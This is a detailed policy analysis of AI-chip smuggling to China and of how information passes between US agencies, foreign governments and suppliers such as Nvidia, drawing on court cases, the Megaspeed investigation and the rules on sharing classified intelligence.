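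Of the known cases, Operation Gatekeeper comes closest to combining records the way information sharing is supposed to. Its main figure so far, Alan Hao Hsu, and the Houston company he owned pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

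O'Neill (2025), a BIS agent, describes in *Criminal Complaint* how agents found one large consignment. On 10 May 2025 they interviewed a representative of an American logistics company that stored and moved goods for a Chinese one. The Chinese company's orders gave the weight and size of the pallets but not their contents, which the paperwork would normally describe. The representative had seen Nvidia markings on the goods, and gave the agents photographs and delivery orders. Fourteen pallets were waiting in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two days later an undercover agent watched workers there cover Nvidia's labels with labels for an apparently fictitious brand. BIS detained the goods the next day.

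The government already had signs of the same scheme in its export filings. Another BIS agent, Fox (2025), writes in *Criminal Complaint* that agents searched the filings in May 2025 and found that a New York shipping company had been declaring suspicious consignments since 12 March, about two months earlier. The company described the goods as adapters, left the export classification blank and gave an air freight facility near Toronto as the final destination.

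BIS's published red flags include a freight business as the final destination, so a routine search might have found these filings sooner. But many honest exporters of ordinary parts presumably submit vague descriptions and leave fields blank, so such a search would have had low precision, like the screen in the invented example. The logistics company knew the boxes contained Nvidia goods but didn't have the export filings that described them as adapters. Together, the photographs and the filings made an innocent explanation unlikely.

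O'Neill doesn't explain what opened the investigation, or whether the logistics company or the agents made contact first. If the agents did, the case is better evidence of ordinary detective work than of voluntary reporting. Either way, the useful report came from a firm that had neither made nor sold the chips. Much of the guidance on AI chips is for sellers, although warehouses and freight companies handle the boxes.

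The detention then produced more information. According to Fox, the people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them and offered $1 million for their return. They sent six inspectors to check the goods before paying. At least four worked for the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, and prosecutors later charged the subsidiary's chief executive, Benlin Yuan. The Justice Department has not announced a conviction of Yuan or of Fanyue Gong, who is accused of organising the relabelling.

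Agents had to keep quiet to learn this. A public warning in May about the fictitious brand would have helped other warehouses recognise it, but the network would have learned that officials had the chips. The charges became public in December, almost seven months later. Officials could have privately warned selected firms in the meantime, but each warning would have increased the risk of a leak. Secrecy helps investigators trace a whole network, but it leaves suppliers without information they need to avoid the next bad order.

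### American buyers and domestic sales

In four of the six US cases, the company that obtained the chips was American. This helps the smuggler, and the red flags for foreign buyers do little to counter it. A sale within the United States normally needs no export licence and creates no export filing, and the new monthly reports don't cover it. The filing comes later, when the American buyer or its freight forwarder sends the goods abroad, and the smuggler may be the one who writes it.

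The case of ALX Solutions, a Californian company, shows how obvious signs of diversion can be to someone who sees the export papers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, its owners set it up 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips in question. It named freight forwarders as the final customers, classified the chips as low-technology goods and took payments from companies that were not on the shipping papers. It also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore. The alleged scheme ran from October 2022 to July 2025, a long time for such signs to go unanswered, although the date of the failed check is not public.

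A firm selling to ALX would have seen an American customer with an American address. It might have noticed that ALX was new, but so were many of the firm's honest customers. Janford Realtor should have been easier to spot. It was a Florida company that, according to EconoTimes, had never completed a property deal, and prosecutors say it bought AI chips to send to China through Malaysia and Thailand. CBS News reports that about 400 A100 chips were exported. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, according to Courthouse News, so officials acted before the scheme was complete.

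In the Earthmade case, a foreign government may have had the missing information. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the company's owner. Prosecutors say he gave manufacturers false papers naming customers in Malaysia and Singapore. One order of 27 H100 servers, worth about $7.6 million, went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an associate of Lui's emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

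Nobody has said publicly why the official received this email or what happened to it. The official may have had no duty to act, since the broken rules were American. But if the email is genuine, someone in the Malaysian government had a direct statement of diversion while the manufacturer had only the false paperwork. A warning based on it could have had near-perfect precision. The warning would have had to pass from a Malaysian office to BIS and then to the manufacturer, and it could only have helped with the next order because the sale had already happened.

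### Which schemes end up in court

These cases are a biased sample of diversion. Orders that a warning stopped early rarely lead to prosecution, because a buyer who has received nothing is a less attractive target and may be abroad. The Thai orders are an exception. If BIS sent a hundred letters that each ended a sale, the public record might contain no trace of them, and the letters would look useless. The sample also omits schemes that nobody noticed, which makes detection look better than it is.

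Prosecutors also need defendants they can reach. The six US cases all involve people or companies with a base in the United States. A reseller in Malaysia who buys from a distributor in Singapore and sells to a dealer in Shenzhen may break the same rules but stay where American police cannot arrest them. Other countries prosecute some of these cases. EconoTimes reports that Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. All six US cases concern the movement of hardware, and none involves remote access.

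Officials' choices also affect which cases become known. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* cites unnamed sources who said that dozens of investigations stalled inside the Commerce Department. A spokesman for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick denies this.

The court papers are also poor evidence on whether suppliers' reports start investigations. Agents write affidavits to justify an arrest, and O'Neill states that his doesn't contain everything he knows. An agent who received a tip from a chip company would have good reason to leave it out. Nvidia says that its work with law enforcement "has led to prosecutions", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but doesn't say which ones. Where the table says "not public", a supplier's report may or may not have started the investigation.

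The cases are also old, since nearly all the conduct took place between late 2022 and 2025, before the monthly reports and the licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore existed, and mostly before BIS published its red flags for AI chips. They can show where information was lost under the earlier rules, but not whether the new rules work. If past delays are a guide, the first prosecutions that could show this are about two years away.

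### The cases against the estimated total

The Super Micro, Earthmade and Gatekeeper cases together involve almost $3 billion of servers and chips. Earthmade's order priced each H100 at about $35,000, including its share of the server, and at that price $3 billion would buy around 85,000 H100s. This is about 13% of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 and 2025, and between 5% and 29% across the range of that estimate.

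The comparison is rough. The $3 billion includes chips that agents intercepted and servers that prosecutors haven't specifically traced to China, so the share could be lower. But many of the Super Micro servers may have contained B200s, which provide more computing power per dollar, and this would raise the share. Epoch AI's estimate also relies partly on the same allegations, so the percentage is not an independent measure of the catch rate. The percentage also excludes Megaspeed, which faces no charges.

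One buyer accounts for more than four-fifths of the $3 billion. The servers that Super Micro's customer allegedly diverted in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than everything in the Earthmade and Gatekeeper cases combined. The invented example treated all orders as the same size, but a system could flag 90% of diverting orders and still miss most of the chips if the largest buyer's orders were among the remaining 10%. Officials and suppliers with limited time would probably do best to examine the biggest accounts repeatedly, including those that have already passed a check.

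Sharing could also help estimate how much diversion goes unnoticed, which prosecutions can't do. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many fish in a second catch are marked. Suppliers and officials could similarly compare the smugglers each had confirmed separately. In the invented example, suppliers find 80, officials find 50 and 40 are on both lists, so the estimate is 80 times 50 divided by 40, which gives the correct total of 100. The method needs the two searches to be independent. If both tended to find the careless smugglers and the overlap were 50, the estimate would fall to 80 and miss the careful ones. The method would still be a better basis for an estimate than detection rates borrowed from tax evasion, but both sides would have to record who found each smuggler first.

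## The Megaspeed investigation, 2024 to 2026

CBS News reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, bought up to $13 billion of Nvidia servers. It developed data centres across Southeast Asia and reportedly served Chinese customers, including Alibaba. Providing cloud services to Chinese customers is not inherently illegal, according to NDTV Profit, but US authorities suspected that some of Megaspeed's chips were being sent on to China. Megaspeed denies this, and prosecutors have not charged it. The case is the best-documented example of a government and a supplier each asking the other for information about suspected diversion. BIS asked Nvidia about Megaspeed, and Nvidia later asked BIS about the investigation.

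The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry had given its own four days earlier, reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from two House committees in private on 2 December. The Republican majority on one of them, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, summarised his answers in *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Many other details, which outsiders cannot easily check, come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, whose story the Hindustan Times published as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*.

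| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce notices suspicious activity and opens an investigation | Commerce and Justice |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs open their own investigation | The Straits Times |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Justice |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officers carry out an end-use check and interview Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive | Commerce and Justice |
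| August 2025 | Teter emails the investigators to ask about the case | NDTV Profit |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newest chips into Malaysia | Hindustan Times |
| Late 2025 | The Justice Department asks BIS to pause its work | Hindustan Times |

The two departments say only that Justice took the lead after the June check, without giving a date.

### A records request that also warned the supplier

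BIS asked for Nvidia's records in May 2025 to gather evidence, but Nvidia also learned from the request that one of its big customers was under suspicion. According to the official account, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the departments did not explain Nvidia's decision. The request is the obvious explanation. If it was the reason, it had the same effect as a red-flag letter, about 17 months before BIS warned the public.

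The June date is disputed. Teter told the House committees that he ordered the block in October 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified under oath the next day that Teter had added Megaspeed to the list in June, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

Some of the other evidence fits October better. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and was told no. That would be an odd question if Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, unless it asked before then. According to Bloomberg's sources, Teter also told a White House official in about August 2026 that Nvidia had stopped because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. That publicity began in October 2025, when The New York Times first reported the US investigation. Nvidia may have made two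 decisions, such as a hold in June and a wider block in October, but neither Teter's nor Jensen Huang's reported testimony includes that explanation.

Whichever date is right, the chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025, worth about $787 million, arrived after Nvidia had decided to stop supplying the company. Some could have been earlier orders. Teter also told the committees that Nvidia might not have passed the block on to the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia. Much of Megaspeed's hardware came through such firms, so a block on only Nvidia's own sales would not have covered it. Megaspeed was also still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, which could have reassured a server maker with doubts.

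BIS could have warned the server makers itself, with Project Guardian requests naming Megaspeed. Whether it did is not public.

### Nvidia's count of the chips

Nvidia also supplied information to BIS. Its staff visited Megaspeed's sites several times, and it sent BIS the inventory checks. Nvidia described the sites as 12 facilities belonging to eight companies in three countries. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be.

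Bloomberg compared Nvidia's figures with trade records and found that Nvidia's tally for the US government left out 50,000 chips that Megaspeed had bought through Nvidia's hardware partners. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had since checked other Megaspeed warehouses that contained the missing hardware, but it would not say how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data centre operators on Nvidia's list told Bloomberg that they had none of Megaspeed's hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that.

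A gap of 50,000 chips would equal about a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, which is about 466,000. But chips missing from a supplier's tally have not necessarily gone to China, and Nvidia may have made an honest mistake, since it often cannot see what server makers sell. Even an honest mistake would weaken Nvidia's assurance to BIS, because inspectors who start from an incomplete list can find every chip on it and miss the rest.

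Bloomberg found the problem by checking import data and asking landlords. BIS had used similar trade data in 2024 to compile its list of suppliers to Russia, so it could have run the same comparison, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

Teter also told the committees that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips could be a counting error for a customer the size of Megaspeed, but they would be about a tenth of the order for the invented Malaysian company with its 512 chips. A fixed allowance also gives smugglers a reason to use many small buyers, since twenty front companies that each "lost" 50 chips could divert 1,000 without exceeding it. An allowance proportional to the size of the order would be better.

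In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them. Legally, however, awareness of a high probability of diversion also counts as knowledge. US authorities have not charged Nvidia or Huang with any offence.

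### Singapore's separate investigation

Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 without a request from any other country. The Home Affairs Ministry says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS check. By that account, Singapore's police spent four months investigating the same company as BIS without knowing it.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police were looking for false declarations. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. They could not learn this from the declarations in Singapore, so they needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up, and from Super Micro, which had supplied servers.

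Singaporean officials raised this with their US counterparts at a meeting on 7 July and, from September 2025, repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help in getting Super Micro to cooperate. The ministry says it has received "limited information or assistance". In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had made false declarations. They returned her passport on 26 February, and she left the same day. They gave her a stern warning for inaccurately playing down her role at Megaspeed, and Singapore has barred her from returning.

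US records might not have changed that result. But once she left, US investigators lost the chance to question her again in a country whose police had held her passport for eight months.

The US agencies have not given their reasons. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the State Department had nothing to add, the FBI did not reply, and the Justice Department pointed to its March 2026 announcement of the Super Micro charges. Before March, prosecutors may have wanted to protect that case, but this reason became weaker once the charges were announced. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026) reports that the home affairs minister told parliament on 8 April that US officials had still not approached his government to share information about Singapore entities in the indictment.

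Poor contact between the two governments also leaves each more dependent on what companies say. Megaspeed told Bloomberg that Singapore's investigation had ended earlier in 2026 "with no adverse action", but the ministry says its police are still investigating the company and six people. Teter told the White House official that Alice Huang overstated her role at Megaspeed, whereas Singapore's police had concluded that she was understating it. Singapore had not yet published that conclusion, so Teter may not have known of it. An American official who had received it from Singapore would have had reason to question his account.

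### Nvidia's questions to investigators

Teter testified that his enquiries stemmed from a 2025 meeting at which Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives discussed Singapore's investigation of Alice Huang with her and a Megaspeed lawyer. Teter learned of the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to the lawyer and to Alice Huang, then called Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS. Bloomberg's sources say Teter asked whether BIS had played a part in Alice Huang's detention in Singapore, which it had not. Kessler directed him to the enforcement staff.

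In August 2025, Teter emailed the investigators and said that Kessler had authorised the contact. They declined to meet him. By his account, officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to give him information about an ongoing investigation. The staff forwarded his email to Kessler, who told them within hours to keep following the rules. NDTV Profit, summarising The New York Times, found no evidence that Kessler ordered them to share information or change their findings.

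Bloomberg's sources say that in the weeks after Teter's first call, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, a rule the agency applied to no other company. They say managers also told staff not to mention Megaspeed or its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in external communications. Both instructions could have ordinary purposes, since a single contact point prevents duplicate requests and silence can protect an investigation. But shortly before the large imports of November 2025, staff who followed the second instruction literally could not have named Megaspeed in a warning to a server maker.

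Kessler also needed Nvidia's help with other work. In early 2026, he sent Teter draft national security conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Teter showed them to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their comments and, at Kessler's request, presented their position to US officials on an interagency call. A CBS News source said the two men spoke several times a day. BIS often needs technical advice from the industry it regulates, so regular contact is not improper in itself, but it becomes a problem when an official who relies on a company for help also decides what investigators may ask it.

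The handover to the Justice Department has two possible explanations. Bloomberg's sources say the department normally works with BIS once a case becomes criminal, and prosecutors often want other agencies to hold back so that they don't disturb the evidence. The New York Times reported that officials were also worried that Commerce's dealings with Nvidia could compromise the investigation. No public evidence shows that Teter's approach caused the transfer. Whatever the reason, the pause held up possible restrictions on sales to Megaspeed. BIS can restrict sales to a company without proving a crime, and Bloomberg's sources say it already had enough evidence to act.

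BIS says it "conducts all enforcement strictly by the book". Nvidia says it answers officials' questions, passes on information from the field, asks them for guidance and works promptly to resolve allegations of diversion.

### The delayed listing and the stalled cases

BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the end-use check. The need for secrecy explains little of that delay, because Alice Huang had known of the investigation since agents interviewed her in June 2025, and newspapers had been writing about it since October 2025.

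Other departments had wanted to act sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that his department and others agreed on listing Megaspeed but that Commerce "has the pen", according to Lotz and Pantazi (2026), in *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*. They add that a classified memo warning about Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang reached Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The interagency committee decides on listings, but BIS has to issue the rule. Bessent did not say whether the committee had voted, so Commerce may have delayed acting on a decision or may have kept the committee from making one. A deadline for publishing the committee's decisions, with a written explanation to Congress if BIS missed it, would fix only the first problem.

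The BIS rule cites a "significant risk" that the seven are or will become involved in diversion but does not state that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not need proof of diversion to list the company. One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion a mistake and says Apex never diverted restricted chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*.

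CBS News' sources allege that Megaspeed was one of many stalled cases. One of them said the department had "50 or 60 investigations" involving Nvidia chips and third-party companies, and cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives, including Teter and Jensen Huang. A Commerce official said that cases on some high-volume exporters "just went away". Frustrated investigators began sending leads to the FBI, and some of those leads grew into cases involving billions of dollars of chips. Lutnick's spokesman called any allegation that Lutnick interfered "completely false".

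The figure of 50 or 60 comes from one unnamed person, and investigations also close because the evidence runs out. The joint statement is a weak rebuttal, though. It cites an eighteen-fold rise in penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that covers all export cases, and a few large settlements could account for much of it. BIS's case files would be much better evidence, since they should show how many chip cases were open at the start of 2025, when and why each one closed, and whether the closures followed meetings with Nvidia.

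Congress may obtain some of those files. Jensen Huang answered questions from House members for more than 11 hours on 1 December and appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. There he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records, however tangential (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee then authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to testify on 17 December. Lutnick says he will attend and has "nothing to hide" (CBS News, *Senate Banking Committee authorizes subpoena to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*). House Democrats have opened their own investigation into whether Nvidia influenced the department.

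### Rules for a supplier with a stake in the answer

Nvidia was giving BIS evidence about a customer that had bought billions of dollars of its products. If that evidence pointed to diversion, Nvidia stood to lose the customer, and investigators might ask what Nvidia had known when it made each sale. A supplier can therefore be an informant, a beneficiary of the sale and a possible subject of the investigation at once. These roles can distort what officials hear even if the supplier doesn't lie. For example, its staff may stop searching once they have found enough chips to be reassured.

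In this case there was a personal conflict as well. Jensen Huang admitted in November 2026 that he had had an affair with Alice Huang. When House members asked Teter whether his chief executive had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, he said one "must consider the possibility". Nvidia says that Teter did not know of the affair when he called Kessler.

A contact rule could let suppliers volunteer information to investigators at any time but bar them from asking about an open case. A supplier that needs to know whether it may keep selling to a customer could ask BIS's licensing staff and get a written reply. Nvidia's claim that the government told it not to worry about cutting off Megaspeed shows why the reply should be in writing. The official who answered may not have known about the investigation, or BIS may have wanted the sales to continue so that it could see where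 the chips went. A written reply would at least identify who gave the answer. BIS would have to word its replies carefully, because if it refused to answer about one customer, the supplier, and perhaps the customer, would learn that something was wrong.

Senior officials outside the case team would log each conversation with a supplier about a named customer or investigation, including who asked for what. The department's inspector general could compare the log with decisions on the case. The log would show, for example, whether the order to route requests through Kessler followed Teter's call. Suppliers' tips should go in the case file, not the log, because firms would report less if political appointees could read every suspicion they passed on.

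Recusal is harder at BIS because one under secretary runs both licensing and enforcement. Kessler could still set priorities and budgets while a career enforcement official approves questions to Nvidia and decisions about its customers. At a supplier, anyone who has a personal tie to a customer, or whose pay depends on its orders, would stay out of compliance decisions about that customer and out of conversations with the government. This works only if people disclose their ties, which Jensen Huang did not do. The company would therefore need to ask executives to declare any ties whenever officials ask about a customer.

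Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, did not specify in his testimony whom the compliance officer will report to. An officer who reported to Huang would have struggled to question his dealings with Megaspeed, so reporting to the board committee would be safer.

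Better rules on contact would not have produced an accurate count of Megaspeed's chips. For the largest accounts, BIS could require a supplier-funded audit, but BIS should choose the auditor, give it import records to check against, and receive the results first.

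## Classified intelligence and what can be passed to firms

In spring 2026, while the Megaspeed investigation was still open, a small group of senior US officials read a classified memo about Alice Huang. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, oversaw its drafting. Homeland Security News Wire's *I'm a Counterintelligence Expert* dates the memo to late March. It relied on electronic surveillance and went only to officials with high-level security clearances, according to NDTV's *A Chinese Spy, Nvidia's CEO And A Secret Memo*. The public learned of it in November.

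The memo cited intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency, had recruited Alice Huang to collect information on Jensen Huang, according to Barnes, Mickle and colleagues in *China's top spy agency recruited woman who targeted Nvidia's Jensen Huang*. Nvidia's chief executive says nobody in government told him. Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) quotes his testimony that he never received a "defensive" briefing about her, a warning that officials sometimes give to Americans whom foreign spies may be targeting. Such a briefing could have revealed that she was under surveillance, as Tom's Guide's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang reportedly targeted by suspected Chinese spy* explains, but nobody has shown that this was why he wasn't briefed. President Trump was also wary of disrupting chip sales and trade with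 China, according to people cited in International Business Times UK's *Trump Was Briefed on Alleged Chinese Intelligence Operation* (2026).

Officials still disagree about what the intelligence means. In late November, intelligence officials told Congress that the ministry had approached Alice Huang and that she had stayed in contact with it, but that they had no sign she had passed on anything significant. Business Today's *No evidence Alice Huang was directed by Chinese intelligence to spy* reports that some officials considered her links circumstantial because the Chinese state can compel business leaders to keep in touch with its security services. China's embassy in Washington called the allegations a smear.

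### From a secret report to a warning

Suppose a US intelligence agency intercepts a call in which the director of the invented Malaysian company tells a dealer in Shenzhen that the 64 servers will leave Johor a week after inspectors visit. Turning a report of that call into something a supplier can use takes several steps, and an agency can stop the process at any of them.

The agency that produces the report, its originator, decides how secret it is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 710* requires originators to choose the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive limits on sharing. They can still require other agencies to ask permission before passing a report on. If an allied government made the intercept, the originator will normally need that government's consent too. BIS may therefore be able to read the report but not share any of it.

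The originator can make sharing easier by writing a "tear line", a shorter version of the report that gives its substance without revealing how the agency got it. The name comes from tearing the page at that line and handing over the lower part. A 2012 directive, which the Federation of American Scientists (2012) quotes, tells agencies to write tear lines "for the broadest possible readership". Under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017), agencies must also classify them at the lowest level that protects the source. That level may still be too high for a supplier, since the tear line of a Top Secret report can itself be Secret.

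The intercepted call could produce any of these versions.

| Version | Invented text | What a leak would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | "On 3 February the director told a Shenzhen dealer by phone that the servers would leave Johor a week after the inspection" | That somebody was listening to one of two phones |
| Secret tear line | "The director plans to send the servers to China after an inspection" | That somebody in a small circle is an informant or under surveillance |
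| Unclassified tear line | "The company is likely to divert servers" | Little, since many kinds of evidence could support it |
| Name only | "Look out for orders from this company" | Almost nothing |

The timing is the most valuable detail and also the most revealing, but the server maker doesn't need it. BIS can use the timing itself by sending its inspectors back two weeks after the first visit, and can give the server maker only the warning about diversion.

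BIS can also look for the same facts in open records. If the company register links the director to an earlier firm, and trade records show that firm shipping electronics to Hong Kong, BIS can cite both in its warning. The server maker can then check the reasons for the warning, and the intercept stays secret. The search takes time, though, and the servers may ship before BIS finishes.

The originator has no obligation to start this process for a smuggling case. US agencies have a formal duty to warn, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists among current rules, but it concerns threats of killing, serious injury or kidnapping. Originators have a reason to be too cautious, because protecting a source preserves their access to intelligence, while the harm from diverted chips falls on others.

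### Who at a firm may hear more

Officials can tell a firm more if someone there is allowed to receive classified information. In the United States, that person needs a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and need to know the particular information. A firm that will hold classified material also needs a facility clearance. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the firm for one, normally because the firm needs the information to carry out a contract, so wanting warnings about customers would not usually be enough.

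Some chip and server companies may have cleared staff because they sell to the armed forces. Those employees may work in a separate division from the people who handle orders from Malaysia, and they aren't allowed to repeat classified information to uncleared colleagues. If officials tell a cleared lawyer at the server maker about the intercepted call, the lawyer can't explain to the sales manager why the order is a problem. Officials would have to agree beforehand on what the lawyer may do, such as placing a hold without giving a reason, and the firm would need a rule barring sales staff from lifting the hold.

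For a single case, officials can use a temporary read-in. They vet one person, have them sign a non-disclosure agreement, brief them in a secure room and keep the papers. This is faster than clearing a company, but it leaves the same problem of what the person can say back at work.

A firm's senior managers are not always safe to brief. The government normally has to clear a firm's most senior manager before it grants a facility clearance. At Nvidia that would be Jensen Huang, whose relationship with Alice Huang was the subject of the memo. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors have charged a co-founder who sat on the board and who denies the charges. If officials had shared a secret warning with Super Micro's leaders in 2024, they might have told one of the people they were looking for. Officials can go to the board or the general counsel instead. The director of national intelligence, Jay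 Clayton, recommended that Nvidia's board investigate the matter, according to Business Today, although the story was already public by then.

Classified intelligence is harder to share with foreign firms and staff. Normally only US citizens can hold a US clearance, with rare exceptions for limited access, and a foreign company can't hold a US facility clearance. An American subsidiary of a foreign group can obtain one only if it accepts measures that block its parent's access to classified information. But much of the AI chip supply chain is foreign. TSMC is Taiwanese, many resellers are small local companies in Southeast Asia, and the employee best placed to recognise the Malaysian director may be a Malaysian sales manager in Johor.

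If the originator agrees, US officials can instead give the report to the government of Malaysia or Singapore, which can warn the firm under its own laws. That government must then protect the source too, and the two governments need a working relationship, which Washington and Singapore apparently lacked over Megaspeed.

### What BIS can see

The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, is not one of the 18 agencies in the US intelligence community, according to Homeland Security News Wire, so BIS relies mostly on those agencies for classified intelligence. BIS staff use intelligence when they refuse licences and choose companies for the Entity List, according to Kurland (2024), then the senior career official in BIS's enforcement arm, in *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*.

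A September 2025 article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, reports that BIS has an Information Triage Unit to review intelligence on foreign buyers, but that such resources are scarce and underused. BIS reacts to whatever reports arrive instead of having agencies collect information on particular smuggling networks. The article proposes seating analysts from the CIA and the National Security Agency beside BIS enforcement staff. Another piece by the same contributors, published by CNAS (2025), blames policy trade-offs within the government more than a lack of technical capacity, but adds that BIS needs more secure rooms and classified workstations.

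Official reviews found problems in both how classified information is shared and how BIS uses it. *Export Controls* (2025), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, describes reports that BIS writes on the risks posed by foreign buyers. BIS keeps them on a Secret-level website that few staff at the Defense and Energy departments can open, although both departments help to decide licence applications. Energy officials sometimes didn't know that a report existed. Reviewing officials said they had at times recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute procedure, where everyone sees more of the evidence. BIS's main licensing system is unclassified and the one it uses to consult other departments is classified, so documents don't pass easily between them. The Commerce Department accepted GAO's recommendation to give the other departments access.

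Limited language skills and old computer systems are also obstacles. In a January 2024 review by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, a former official recalled that BIS had one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites this and adds that BIS's core computer systems date from 2006. Licensing officers could search for only one company at a time, and in some fields a search for "Inc." would miss a company filed under "Incorporated". A smuggler could therefore avoid a match with a report BIS already holds by slightly changing a company's name. BIS officials estimated that modernisation would cost $100 million.

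In 2024 BIS automated part of this work with a system that checks the foreign parties on every licence application against intelligence holdings, which staff had previously done by hand, according to WorldECR (2025). Checks on goods that need no licence remained weaker. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined how analysts chose shipments for end-use checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The analysts drew on intelligence reports and millions of shipping records, but searched largely by hand. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and most didn't say that they used BIS's guidelines on which transactions to target. The audit concerns Russia and covers a period before much of the chip smuggling, but the same office selects checks for every destination.

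An originator deciding whether to share a sensitive report will also consider whether BIS can keep it safe. In tests between May 2024 and April 2025, inspectors posing as intruders took more than 100,000 fictitious records from BIS networks. On two of the three networks, BIS noticed nothing for about nine days, until the inspectors deliberately set off alarms. They also found that three employees had saved login details for a classified system on an unclassified network. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) notes that the department judged this risk low because the accounts were inactive or had expired passwords. BIS accepted all 13 of the report's recommendations. But Chinese hackers had already broken into BIS email accounts in July 2023. Anyone who obtained a list of the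 companies BIS suspects could warn them to change their names. Suppliers have the same reason to worry about the reports they send to BIS.

### Does classification block useful sharing?

Officials who want to keep their secrets, and critics who think that secrecy makes warnings useless, can both appeal to the same argument. It has three premises:

1. The information that would decide whether to stop an order is secret.
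2. The government can't release it without losing something valuable, such as a source.
3. Firms can't act on a warning without the reasons for it.

If all three are true, then classification prevents governments from giving firms useful warnings.

The decisive information is often not secret. BIS drew its 2024 supplier lists from commercial data. The Megaspeed investigation also began with something anyone on the site could have seen. In September 2024 a BIS official found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes at a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia, which raised the suspicion that someone would ship it onward after the inspection. This account of the inspection comes from *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of The New York Times' reporting.

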